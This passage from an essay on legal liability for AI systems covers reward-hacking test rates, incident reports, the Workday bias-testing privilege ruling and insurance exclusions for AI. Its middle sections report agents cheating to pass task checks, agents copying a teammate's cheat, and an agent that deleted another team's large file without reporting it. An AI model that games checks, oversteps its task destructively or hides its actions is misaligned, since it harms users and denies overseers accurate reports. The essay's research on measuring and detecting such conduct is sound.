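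The new framework is weakest on intent because a model can acquire goals in training that nobody chose, which makes its goals poor evidence of its deployer's purpose. A court that inferred the goal from the system's results and then attributed it to the agency would come close to applying the rule that the Supreme Court rejected in *Washington v. Davis*. The inference is much stronger if an employer wrote the goal down, for instance by telling its software to prefer young applicants, but the claimant then hardly needs the framework.

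Mukherjee and Chang could fairly reply that they are proposing a way to organise evidence, and that a court could reject a weak inference. Cost is a more practical objection, because someone who has lost a $600 benefit can't afford experts to map five companies and a dozen AI agents.

### Safety tests help both sides

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to pass the checks on a task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent asked to free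 up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

It would be a mistake to put these rates straight into the Hand formula. Over 2,000 tasks, 0.8% would mean 16 incidents and 62.8% would mean 1,256, but many real tasks may not give the agent an opportunity to cheat, as a test of cheating must. Some cheating is harmless, and a deployer can reduce the damage by limiting what the agent can access. The rates also leave out honest mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name.

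Other agents can also change the rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company that runs agents in teams therefore can't safely rely on a rate measured on single agents. If it catches an agent cheating, reasonable care may include removing the cheat from the record the other agents can read.

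Very low failure rates are also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in no more than 0.02% of tasks, a company would need to observe about 15,000 tasks without a failure, which would take seven and a half years at 2,000 tasks a year. Simulated tasks are much quicker, but somebody has to recognise the failures. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni plants shortcuts in the test tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one.

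Gray Swan's figures are more useful for comparing models. A company that chose a model with a 62.8% rate over one with a 0.8% rate would need a good explanation, such as that the model was much cheaper and the agent could not damage anything in the work it was given.

The figures also serve as a warning to companies, which have now had many. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that similar behaviour could cause harm in real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users, 622 of which describe destructive actions.

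Nobody has verified the users' reports, and they don't show how often agents fail, because they leave out the tasks that went well. But American evidence rules can let a claimant use such reports to show that the company had notice of a danger, as long as she doesn't rely on them to prove that each incident happened. She would normally have to show that the incidents resembled hers and that the company knew or should have known about them. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

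Companies might respond by testing less. In American law, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses a similar worry about repairs. A claimant generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it. No equally general rule protects the results of safety tests, so some companies have turned to their lawyers.

### Workday's privileged bias tests

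The job applicants suing Workday asked for the data, code and results from the company's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, its skills-matching feature. In an order filed on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request because attorney-client privilege protected all three. This privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of court.

The applicants had a reasonable argument that privilege protects communications, not facts, and that data scientists' code is not legal advice. But Workday stated that its lawyers had selected the test data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had never given the results to a regulator. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, quotes Judge Beeler's conclusion that the lawyers' role was "more than mere direction". She reasoned that their choice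 of data could reveal their thinking. She did not doubt that the tests were relevant and, according to Favro's *AI Governance*, found that they had "probative value", though they were not the best evidence of discrimination.

Workday had advertised its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", and the applicants argued that it had given up the privilege by doing so. Judge Beeler disagreed because Workday had only mentioned that the tests existed, and Judge Rita Lin upheld the order on 24 June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* points out that Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. If Workday used good results to defend itself, it would risk having to disclose the data behind them.

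The applicants will also find it hard to run their own test. Judge Beeler held that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because its contracts gave it no right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the customers had already told the applicants to ask Workday. However, the judge ordered Workday to produce the filings about its own workforce that it had made to federal agencies. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the filings could show whether it knew about possible disparities.

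The order encourages companies to test, because their lawyers can find and fix a problem without creating evidence for a claimant. But it also encourages them to keep bad results secret. A company could have its lawyers run a confidential test, then commission a public one only if it expected to do well. The public would see an unrepresentative set of tests, and a court might never learn that the company had known about a serious bias for years.

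A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to test their systems and report the results to a regulator. The law firm Houston Harbaugh advises defendants to keep tests done for legal advice separate from tests done for regulators, because the latter are much harder to keep privileged. Colorado did the opposite when it dropped the impact assessments required by its 2024 Act.

### What insurers will cover

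A company can insure against some of these claims, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Its form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for defamation and similar claims. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. It applies to claims arising from any use of AI by anyone, so evidence that the model was well aligned would not help the policyholder.

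Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy would often be the wrong one. It mainly covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, which does not include electronic data under the standard American form. A company whose agent might delete a customer's database needs cyber or professional liability cover instead.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018 under the name aiSure. It assesses how well a model performs, and the policy can pay out if the model later falls below an agreed standard. Evidence about alignment therefore directly affects the premium. Suppose a policy pays for every wrongful deletion, and the insurer charges $1.40 for each dollar it expects to pay out. Cover would cost $28,000 a year for the agent with a 0.02% failure rate and $700,000 for the one with a 0.5% rate.

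To get the lower price, the company would have to show the insurer its test results, and the insurer might be able to cancel the policy if the company hid bad ones. But a company that shows privileged material to an outsider usually loses the privilege. A company in Workday's position might therefore have to choose between cheaper insurance and keeping its tests out of court.
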